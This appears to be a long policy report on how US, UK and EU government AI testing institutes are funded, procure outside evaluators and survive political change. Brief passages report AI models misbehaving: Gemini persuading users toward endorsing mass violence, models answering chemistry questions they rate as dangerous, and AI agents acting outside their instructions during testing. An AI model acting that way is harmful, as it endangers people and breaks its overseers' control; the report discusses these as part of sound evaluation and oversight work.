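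Timely testing is still possible under procurement rules, but an institute has to look for testers before a model arrives. For example, it could hold one competition in January and sign framework agreements with three biology groups at fixed daily rates. When a model arrived in June, the institute would send one of them an order, and work could begin within days. American agencies can do much the same with indefinite-delivery contracts, which set a minimum and maximum quantity and let officials place orders as needs arise.

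Another quick route is to use organisations the government already has under contract. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the government's assessments of frontier models. These centres already have Defense Department contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The paper acknowledges that adding another assessor would take extra time and money.

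Buying through an existing agreement is fast, but it can leave the buyer with little choice, as CMS found when it ordered HealthCare.gov's marketplace system. An institute should therefore hold a proper competition for its framework agreement, and repeat it often enough for new testing groups to join.

The institute's own work and approvals take up about two thirds of the 107 days in the example. If lawmakers abolished the minimum periods, the contract would still take ten weeks. A team with its own buyers, standard contracts and authority to spend could probably save more time than a change in the law.

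### What a well-funded American centre would cost

IFP estimated in 2026 that the American centre had about $15 million a year available. A limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations for the main risks but with little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners, would need $26 million. A fully equipped one would need at least $84 million.

The full version has four programmes totalling $52 million: $3.5 million to bring AI expertise into government, $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to run evaluations and monitor the field, and $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries. The rest of the budget pays for leadership and support staff, overhead, contracts and computing.

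IFP sets contracts and grants at 10% of the cost of staff and overhead, and computing at 8%. If staff and overhead cost *B*, the total is:

*B* + 0.10*B* + 0.08*B* = 1.18*B*

For a total of $84 million, *B* is 84 ÷ 1.18, or about $71.2 million. The same ratios give these figures for both versions:

| | Limited centre | Full centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and overhead | $22.0 million | $71.2 million |
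| Contracts and grants | $2.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $1.8 million | $5.7 million |
| Total | $26 million | $84 million |

On this estimate, contracts and computing together make up about 15% of the total, so most of the money goes on people. If the estimate is right, slow purchasing rules affect only a small part of the budget.

But "staff" here includes much more than pay. IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal running costs, then adds a 10% buffer. Salaries make up about $36 million of the $84 million, or 43%. Some of the rest pays for things officials have to buy, such as equipment.

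The government's own plan relies even more on purchases. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* asks for another $16.05 million for the centre, of which only $5.1 million, or 32%, is for pay and benefits. The largest other items are:

- $3.0 million for research and development contracts;
- $2.1 million for other services from outside the federal government;
- $1.9 million for communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges;
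- $1.8 million for equipment.

The share for pay is low partly because NIST expects to fill the 34 new posts gradually, so it budgets for only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. With all 34 posts filled, pay and benefits would be about $6.8 million, still well under half of the increase. Purchasing delays could therefore hold up more of the centre's work than one would expect from the 15% figure.

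### Is 8% enough for computing?

The computing estimate looks reasonable for short tests. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor and colleagues ran AI agents 21,730 times on tests such as coding and web navigation for about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. If the full American centre tested 40 models a year, its $5.7 million would allow about $142,000 per model, enough for about 70,000 runs at that price.

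Agents can now work for much longer, and a long run can cost hundreds of times more than a short one. Suppose one attempt at a hard cyber exercise uses 200 million tokens at an average price of $2 per million. Each attempt would cost $400, so the centre could afford about 355 attempts per model, or ten attempts at each of 35 exercises. If each attempt needed a team of ten agents, each using as many tokens, it would cost $4,000. The centre could then afford only 35 attempts per model, enough for ten attempts at each of three exercises. The limited centre would have about $44,000 per model, enough for 11 team attempts.

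A very different AI project suggests heavy use of models can be expensive. According to HM Treasury, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, not to test models, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Still, credits worth up to twice the project's public funding suggest that an 8% allowance may be too low.

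The 8% assumption is therefore probably too low for a centre that wants to test agents thoroughly and pays normal prices. If computing cost five times as much as IFP allows, the full centre would need about $107 million a year, and 27% of that would go to computing. Free use of models would reduce the bill but let developers influence how much testing the centre could do.

### Yearly budgets and a loan

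Congress funds NIST, and with it the testing centre, one year at a time. The American fiscal year starts on 1 October. NIST describes several steps between a request and usable money:

1. The president sends Congress a budget request.
2. Committees in the House and Senate write separate versions, and Congress reconciles them.
3. The president signs the appropriation.
4. NIST drafts a spending plan, which the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review.
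5. Congress approves the plan, and the funds reach NIST.

If Congress doesn't finish its spending bills by October, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at roughly the previous year's level and generally stops them from starting new programmes. A funding increase planned for October can therefore arrive many months late.

A budget request can also be out of date by the time Congress reads it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows NIST preparing its 2028 request while Congress was still considering the one for 2027. IFP notes that officials drew up the 2027 request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the models whose hacking skills caught much of the government unprepared.

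For 2026, Congress set a maximum for the centre's funding but no minimum. Federal Budget IQ quotes the wording, which sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and "up to $10,000,000" for expanding that work through the centre.

The other part of IFP's $15 million comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects. It lent $10 million, spread over 2025 and 2026, for work that included building evaluation tools and testing models. NIST's accounts show $4.3 million from the General Services Administration for IT modernisation in 2025, which was probably the first instalment. The loan got money to the centre outside the normal budget round, but a temporary loan is a poor way to pay for permanent staff. Unless the loan is replaced, the centre's annual funding would fall by about a third in 2027 even if Congress kept the centre's appropriation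 the same.

The administration asked for $27 million for 2027, which is the existing $11 million plus a $16 million increase. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the same total, while Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million, apparently because they include an inflation adjustment for all of NIST's AI work. The request is close to IFP's figure for a limited centre. NIST expects the centre to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase, instead of four. Eight reports would cover about 14 weeks of releases from Google DeepMind alone at its recent pace.

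By late November, two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not settled funding levels, so the centre still couldn't count on the increase requested for that year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. A week later, Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reported that funding levels were still under negotiation, with the continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December.

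Members of both parties want the centre to have more funding. The House bill that Roll Call covered in June would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it and said it was too early to know the right amount. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers the centre would benefit from more resources.

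The administration has other sources of money. IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over about 70% of its main research account. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, and other agencies could pay the centre to test models for them. But taking money from NIST's laboratories would be painful in 2027, since the House version would cut their programme funding from $843.9 million to $725.4 million.

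### Britain can plan further ahead

The British government sets many departmental budgets for several years at once. In its 2025 spending review, it pledged £240 million for UK AISI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Highways Magazine reports that the review's wider AI funding runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's £240 million covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year, close to the £66 million a year the institute reports.

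The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 is for research, technical standards and testing new systems. It was part of a Budget that included more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Spread over four years, the addition would be worth £30 million a year. Over two years, it would be worth £60 million a year and nearly double the institute's regular funding.

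Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, the institute's existing £66 million is worth about $89 million, slightly more than IFP's full American centre would cost. The added £120 million alone would pay for that centre for almost two years.

A four-year budget makes it easier to sign a two-year framework agreement, rent a building or promise a specialist work next spring, although the money isn't guaranteed because a new government can reopen the plan. An American manager who doesn't know whether next year's budget will be $10 million or $27 million will find those commitments much harder to make.

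### Which limit matters most?

Total funding is probably the American centre's tightest limit. With $15 million, it could not run even IFP's limited version, however quickly it signed contracts. The annual budget cycle makes this worse by delaying increases and leaving the centre dependent on a loan. Purchasing rules matter least of the three, because framework agreements, if the centre can afford them, can remove most of the delay.

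The best evidence against this ranking is that in 2025 NIST committed only $38.2 million of its $51 million for AI. The $12.8 million left over was more than the testing centre's appropriation for 2026. NIST also had only 67 full-time equivalents for 81 AI posts. It could carry the unspent money into 2026. But more money would not have produced more testing if managers couldn't hire people or get spending approved. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work in a year with a federal hiring freeze, so they don't show what held back the testing centre.

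In Britain, none of the three limits currently seems to prevent timely testing. UK AISI buys under rules with fixed waiting periods and still reported on Mythos within days. This is good evidence that the rules can be managed, but it doesn't show whether there were other tests the institute wanted to run and couldn't.

The order could change if an institute grew quickly. At IFP's cost per person, the full American centre would have roughly 185 staff, compared with just over 20 in late 2025. If Congress provided $84 million now, the centre would probably struggle to hire and buy fast enough to spend it well in the first year.

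Four kinds of record would settle much of this:

- the dates on which staff asked for each purchase, advertised it, signed the contract and first used what they had bought;
- the tests planned for each model, with the reason whenever staff dropped, shortened or delayed one;
- the money available, committed and spent each month, and the date on which new funds arrived;
- the number of test runs that stopped because they reached a computing limit.

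If testers abandoned work while they still had money, the problem would lie in purchasing, hiring or internal approval, and the purchase dates would help show which. If they ran out of money by June with many tests still to do, the budget would be too small. A rush of contracts every spring, soon after the annual funds arrived, would suggest that the budget cycle was causing delays.

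## Can testing be contracted out without losing control of it?

UK AISI has its own testers but still buys some testing from outside. In July 2025 it hired a small research organisation to study and evaluate models' cyber skills and their ability to act autonomously. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), a notice from the institute's parent department, puts the contract's initial value at £2.5 million and its total value at £5 million. Eighteen organisations bid, and the institute didn't have to take the cheapest offer because quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%.

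Three months later, in October, the Paris group SaferAI won a contract to review the institute's risk assessment methods. The notice on Find a Tender, the government's contracts website, lists SaferAI as the only bidder and cites an "absence of competition for technical reasons". The institute could probably replace a contractor that had 17 rivals, but it may have no alternative for narrower work.

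### What an institute can lose

A testing institute may rely on contractors to write or run its tests, on other suppliers for software and computing, and on developers for the models. Any of them could withdraw or have a stake in the results.

| Supplier | If it leaves | If it has an interest in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor that writes or runs tests | The institute loses the people who know why each question is there, and perhaps the questions too | It may go easy on a client, or exaggerate a danger to win more work |
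| Supplier of software or computing | Testing stops until the institute moves elsewhere, and old results may be impossible to reproduce | It may see secret tests of its own models or of a rival's |
| Developer of the model | The institute can test only what the public can use | It can choose which version to share, for how long and with how much information |

An institute that rents computing power may be renting it from a company whose models it tests, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out computing and also build AI models. If the institute tests a Google model on Google's cloud, it stores its secret questions on Google's computers. Encryption and contract terms reduce the risk that Google will read them, and the institute can run its most sensitive tests on its own machines.

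Reliance on developers is the hardest to reduce. An institute has much more choice about who writes its tests and who owns them afterwards.

### Scale AI's chemistry test

Scale AI published DualChem in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. It has 600 realistic questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas most older benchmarks use openly harmful requests.

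Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. According to FedScoop, they were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the models themselves rated a question as high in risk and low in benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. This finding is probably more useful to officials than the accuracy scores, because it suggests a specific fault that developers could fix.

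CAISSI kept control of one important decision when it chose chemistry as the subject. Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train their models on them, but CAISSI needs its own copy of them. Without one, it would have to ask Scale every time it wanted to test a new model or check an old score.

Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* presents the company as an independent evaluator. But Scale also sells services to AI developers, and in June 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, paid about $14 billion for 49% of the company. These ties are a good reason for CAISSI to run the questions itself, though they don't mean that DualChem favours Meta's models.

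CAISSI also has less power over Scale than an ordinary customer would. Research agreements like theirs usually involve no government money, so CAISSI has no payment to withhold if the work is poor. The partnership took about 20 months to publish its first benchmark. Scale's head of policy says the company could "easily" repeat the process in any field the government cares about. If CAISSI accepted that offer in every field, it would have one supplier for all its tests.

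For now, CAISI divides the work among contractors. Signature Science (2025), a Texas company, announced that the centre had selected it to develop chemical and biological benchmarks under an agreement that lets the centre order up to $3 million of work. The centre places each order separately, so it can stop ordering if the first benchmark is poor.

### Europe's six contracts

The European AI Office has gone further, making contractors part of how it enforces the law. In 2025 it put technical help with AI safety out to tender for a total of €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. There were six contracts, or lots:

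| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over a model | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

For each of the first five lots, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm might happen and what level of risk should cause concern. It then builds new tests, adapts existing public ones and writes a standard procedure for assessing the results. The Office can also order red-teaming or uplift studies when it needs them. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice requires the new evaluation tools to be "private to the Commission". This condition is useful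 because a contractor that sold the same tests to developers would make them worthless to the regulator.

FAR.AI, a non-profit, leads the group that won the first lot. Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the sociotechnical work with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO. That project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

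The budgets are small. The first lot is worth €1.8 million over three years, or €600,000 a year. Split equally among its six organisations, that would be €100,000 a year each, roughly enough for one researcher. All six lots together come to about €3 million a year over the same period, less than a twentieth of UK AISI's regular funding.

Donors may end up paying for part of the work. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, describes a $500,000 grant for the evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's manipulation project. Founders Pledge says the Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own standards, though it has some reason to stress that gap because it is raising money to fill it. The grant would add substantially to a €1.2 million lot, and the Commission can't make a donor renew it.

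The same few organisations also work for different governments. SecureBio (2026) calls the European work its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American centre. SaferAI works for both the Commission and UK AISI. These suppliers can reuse what they have learned, and governments get comparable results. But if SecureBio misunderstood how novices make mistakes in a laboratory, American and European officials could be wrong about the same danger and take each other's results as confirmation.

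The Commission has people who can check this work. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that more than 40 of the Office's staff are in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Some have run tests themselves. The Office and two other members of an international network ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). A year later, the EU promised in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to build up the capacity to evaluate frontier models before release. The contracts can help build that capacity if the Office's own staff learn to run the tests.

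### Inspect and NIST's platform

Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, lets other people check a result. An evaluation written in Inspect consists mainly of a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the attempts. The software also records what the model did. A second team can run the same code on the same model and, if the score differs, compare the records to find out whether the difference came from the model, the procedure or the marking.

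Because the code is open, users could carry on if UK AISI stopped maintaining it, unlike the English hospitals that still needed Fujitsu after it left the NHS programme. But open code doesn't guarantee that a result can be repeated, because a developer may change or withdraw the model, and the institute keeps some of its tests secret. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) describes UK AISI's work on this problem with the research group EvalEval.

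In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that separates the people who supply a test from the people who run it. A different part of NIST from CAISSI operates the platform, called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It works as follows:

1. An outside organisation gives NIST a set of data that others can't get, and a task to perform on it.
2. A developer volunteers a model.
3. NIST runs the model on the data in a closed environment.
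4. NIST publishes the score, along with a measure of how uncertain it is.

A developer therefore can't practise on the questions, and a hospital or laboratory can find out how well models handle its data without building a testing system. But whoever supplied the data still has it. If an AI company supplied a dataset and then entered its own model, NIST would have to check that the company hadn't trained the model on the answers.

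AITE is at an early stage. NIST launched it with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from a single model (NIST, 2026). The platform protects data as controlled unclassified information, so it isn't suitable for classified weapons knowledge. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns that performance on so few tasks may not carry over to new ones. The design is promising for routine comparisons, but it hasn't yet been tried on the dangers that most concern testing institutes.

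### How the FAA lost track of the 737 MAX

American law has long allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate safety checks to people who work for aircraft manufacturers. Boeing paid the salaries of about 1,500 employees in a unit that did certification work on the agency's behalf, and a little over 40 FAA staff supervised them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA certification engineers didn't know about the change.

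The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, according to the Department of Transportation inspector general's report *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8 Certification Process* (2021). The inspector general also found that Boeing's certification staff might not be independent enough of the company.

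A committee of the House of Representatives reached harsher conclusions in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the Boeing representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Some 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

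The FAA always had the power to refuse certification but didn't know enough to use it. An AI institute that relied on a developer's own tests would be in a similar position. The precedent applies less directly to an independent contractor such as SecureBio, whose staff don't work for the company under test. It still shows the risk of supervisors seeing only summaries, which may leave out a change that makes the earlier tests irrelevant.

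### How Britain examined Huawei's equipment

In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff looked for weaknesses in the equipment it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid for it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected to this arrangement in 2013, and the government created an oversight board the following year. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, later chaired the board, which also included Huawei executives.

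The centre's findings were severe, even though Huawei paid for them. In its 2019 annual report, the oversight board said that Huawei had made no material progress on problems raised the year before, and that the board could give only limited assurance that the long-term risks were manageable. An Ernst & Young audit found no major concerns about the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters. This is good evidence that company funding doesn't always lead to favourable findings, at least when the testers have security clearances and answer to a government board.

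The centre examined the source code that Huawei's programmers wrote, but networks run a version compiled from it. For years the centre couldn't confirm that the code it had studied would produce the software in use, so its findings might not have applied to the real equipment. AI testers face a similar problem when a developer gives them one version of a model and releases another.

The centre also couldn't make Huawei improve its engineering. In July 2020 the government told British operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of that year, and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. The immediate reason was new American sanctions on Huawei's supply of chips. Years of critical reports may have made ministers more willing to act, but the centre's findings alone hadn't produced a ban.

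### What has to stay in-house

The two cases suggest that a government can hand over a lot of testing if it keeps four things for itself.

A public testing institute should choose the questions itself, because contractors tend to study what they already know how to measure. Officials should name the subject, such as chemistry, and also decide which kind of attacker to worry about and what result would be alarming. They should also hear about any change to the model that could affect the answer. CAISSI is doing some of this by writing methods for others to follow, as in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

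It should also hold its own secret test data. Otherwise a contractor that leaves can take the test with it, and the government can't tell whether a developer has trained on the questions. This data should include the correct answers, the marking rules and the reasons for both, so that new staff can update them.

The government's own staff must be able to repeat a contractor's results, but they don't need to repeat all of them. If 10% of the results were wrong, an institute that rechecked 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only 2% were wrong, the chance would fall to 33%, so staff should always recheck the most serious results. They must also confirm that the contractor tested the same model that people will use.

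Finally, someone in government needs the authority to reject the work and enough knowledge to see when it is bad. The FAA had the authority but didn't know enough to judge the work. The Huawei centre did have the knowledge, but others made the decisions about the equipment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the questions? | Does the public body hold secret data? | Can it repeat a result? | Can it reject the work? |
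|---|---|---|---|---|
| DualChem | CAISSI chose the subject, and Scale's experts chose the questions | Only if CAISSI has its own copy | Only with the questions and marking rules | It can ignore the benchmark but has no payment to withhold |
| EU contracts | The AI Office and its contractors, in workshops | Yes, under the tender's terms | Yes, if its own staff learn to run the tools | Yes, as a paying customer |
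| Inspect | Whoever writes the evaluation | Yes, each institute can keep its own | Yes, while the model is available | Yes, users can change the code or stop using it |
| NIST's platform | Mainly the organisations that supply data | Yes, though the suppliers have it too | Yes, while NIST can still run the model | Yes, NIST chooses which datasets to accept |

Of the arrangements that depend on outside test-writers, the European contracts provide the most control on paper. Whether they do in practice depends on the 40 or so people in the AI safety unit, who have five risk areas to follow besides their other work. DualChem gives the government the least control. CAISSI could fix much of that by getting the full question set and asking another group to review it.

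### How to tell whether outside testing works

Outside testers can find real problems. FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI told Google, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge. But one success doesn't show how often FAR.AI or any other tester misses problems.

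A government could measure how reliably contractors find dangerous abilities by giving them the same trial as its own testers, in which they look for one planted in a model. If a contractor succeeded in ten trials out of ten, officials could be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of similar cases. Thirty successes out of thirty would raise the 74% to about 90%. Some trials should use models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise a contractor could do well by reporting a dangerous ability every time.

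An institute could also have two contractors and a government team test the same model without seeing each other's results. Frequent disagreement would mean that at least one of them was unreliable. Agreement would be more reassuring if they had written their tests separately.

Officials could check for bias by comparing how severely each contractor judges its own clients and other companies. They would need an in-house team to test the same models, because the clients' models might really be safer. They could also survey the contractor's testers anonymously about pressure from managers or developers. Boeing had that kind of warning in 2016, two years before the first crash.

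## Can a specialist unit survive political change?

The people who choose an institute's tests, guard its secret questions and reject bad work all answer to politicians. A minister can replace them, cut their budget or tell them to stop publishing. Three earlier units of government technologists faced the same risk: Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), the US Digital Service (USDS) and 18F. All three did useful work, but each lost influence, lost staff or was closed after the politicians above it changed.

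### Britain's Government Digital Service

The British government set up GDS in the Cabinet Office in 2011. Departments needed its approval before they spent large sums on technology, an unusual power for a new team, granted by the minister in charge, Francis Maude. In 2012 GDS launched GOV.UK, a single website that replaced those of most departments. In 2014 the government also barred IT contracts worth more than £100 million, with rare exceptions, a limit that every regional contract in the NHS programme had exceeded.

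The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that the spending controls had saved about £1.3 billion over five years. Such savings are the difference between departments' planned and actual spending, so they may include projects that departments would have cut anyway. The small central team also made enemies in large departments, which disliked asking it for permission to spend.

Maude, who had been GDS's patron, left the Cabinet Office after the May 2015 election. Within months, the head of GDS, Mike Bracken, and several senior colleagues had resigned. The Treasury still promised GDS £450 million that November.

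The money didn't restore GDS's authority. GDS had expected 25 million people to use Verify, its system for proving identity online, by 2020. By February 2019 only 3.6 million had signed up, and the tax authority was still running its own login system. In 2021 ministers gave the spending controls to a separate office. Labour moved GDS and that office into the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2024, and in January 2025 announced that they would merge under the GDS name. It had taken about ten years and a change of government for GDS to regain much of what it lost in 2015.

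### The US Digital Service and 18F

The White House created USDS in August 2014, after the HealthCare.gov rescue. It sent small teams of engineers to agencies in trouble. In 2022, for example, it helped the Postal Service launch a website where people could order free COVID-19 tests, and the site worked from the first day. 18F, a unit in the General Services Administration, started a few months before USDS and charged agencies for its help. The two units worked together on Login.gov, which lets people use one account for many federal services.

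Both units survived Donald Trump's first term and the change to a Democratic administration in 2021. But on the first day of Trump's second term, in January 2025, an executive order renamed USDS the US DOGE Service and made it the home of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Managers dismissed about 40 of the original staff in February, and another 21 resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems. On 1 March the General Services Administration closed 18F and told its staff of about 90 that their work was not critical.

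USDS already had a place in the White House and working relationships with agencies' technical staff, which made it a convenient base for a project with quite different aims. A unit can therefore keep its budget and its place on the organisation chart but stop doing the job it was founded to do.

### What protected them and what didn't

| | GDS | USDS | 18F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political backing | Strong until Maude left in 2015 | Strong from the White House until 2025 | Weaker, since it was further from the president |
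| Founding law | None | None | None |
| Money | Cabinet Office budget | White House budget, plus $200 million from Congress in 2021 | Fees from other agencies |
| Use to departments | Runs GOV.UK, but also policed their spending | Emergency help | Advice and software they chose to pay for |
| Outcome | Lost influence, then regained it | New purpose, and most original staff gone | Closed |

GDS succeeded early on because a powerful minister protected it, but it lost that protection when the minister left. Money helped GDS survive the minister's departure but didn't keep it strong. 18F charged fees, which should have made it less dependent on politicians, because paying customers are evidence that a service is worth having. But 18F didn't fully cover its costs in its early years, and an inspector general found in 2016 that it had lost almost $32 million. The loss gave critics an argument against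 18F, though the people who closed it in 2025 would probably have done so anyway.

Being useful protected the products more than it protected the teams that built them. Login.gov outlived 18F because agencies and millions of users depended on it, and no British government could easily switch off GOV.UK. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, would probably outlive the institute for the same reason, but its users could not replace the institute's access to unreleased models.

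None of the three units had a founding law, so their record can't show whether such a law would have saved them. It took only an executive order to remove USDS and a decision inside one agency to remove 18F.

### The American testing centre in 2026

CAISI has no founding law either, and its leadership changed repeatedly during 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. ABC News described Burns as having been hired and then fired within days.

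Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official told reporters that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department would announce a new director in the coming weeks. Almost 16 weeks later there was still no permanent director. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST only on 30 June, was doing both jobs.

The centre was also losing ground to other agencies. An executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the testing centre to pause its public reports on models while the government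 carried out the order. The centre would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

The argument for the pause was reasonable. A detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws could help attackers choose their tools, and officials were worried about what Anthropic's Mythos could do. But a government can leave out dangerous details and still publish the main findings, as UK AISI often does.

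Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 30 June letter to two White House officials, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios. In the letter, published with Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he made a case that the administration might have been expected to like. He argued that open findings help American companies and researchers, and that the centre had shown the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and where DeepSeek's had security flaws. He wanted the NSA and the centre to work together, and asked for publication only "to the extent possible".

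Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause, according to Gizmodo. *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer took over his job in November. The new director could treat the centre better or worse, but its freedom to publish still depends heavily on who holds a few White House posts.

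### What the centre has published since

The centre did not go silent. NIST lists these among its later publications:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July;
- a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July;
- an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August;
- guidance on AI incidents, in October;
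- the draft guidance on uplift studies, in November.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was informative and came only a week after Moonshot released the model. It describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, so the report also gave the public some information about them, though mainly as a group.

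*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary steps for organisations whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The centre wrote it with the NSA and CISA, two of the agencies that had been given the classified work in June. This suggests that both agencies still found the centre's staff useful, a form of protection that doesn't depend on one official.

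But every model assessment that NIST lists after June is of a Chinese model. The pause therefore looks more like a limit on public reports about American companies than a general ban. It is hard to say how many such reports the public missed, because the centre's assessments from the months before the pause also covered Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. Meanwhile UK AISI kept publishing tests of named OpenAI models, so in late 2026 Britain was the only source for a government's view of the newest American models.

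In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials there could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The evidence for the arrangement is two anonymous accounts, and neither source is reported to have described a changed finding. An informal arrangement is still a worry because it leaves no public record of who asked for a change.

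### The British institute

UK AISI has had a much easier time. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it, Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and it still had support under Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister by September 2026. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that Sunak deserved credit for the institute and called it "a global asset", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). His praise is a good sign, because new governments often want to replace their opponents' creations with their own.

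The praise is weaker evidence of how the institute would do under a hostile government. USDS and 18F each survived two changes of party before the third ended them. Suppose a durable institute has a 95% chance of surviving any one change of government and a fragile one has a 60% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, an institute that survives one change has a 61% chance of being durable, and one that survives two has only a 71% chance. UK AISI has been through one change of party, and the new governing party already agreed that the institute was worth having.

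UK AISI's legal position is also weak, because it is a research organisation within DSIT and no law requires it to exist. A science secretary could merge it with another team, change its remit or spend its money on something else without a new act of Parliament. The institute's name and stated focus have already changed once, from safety to security.

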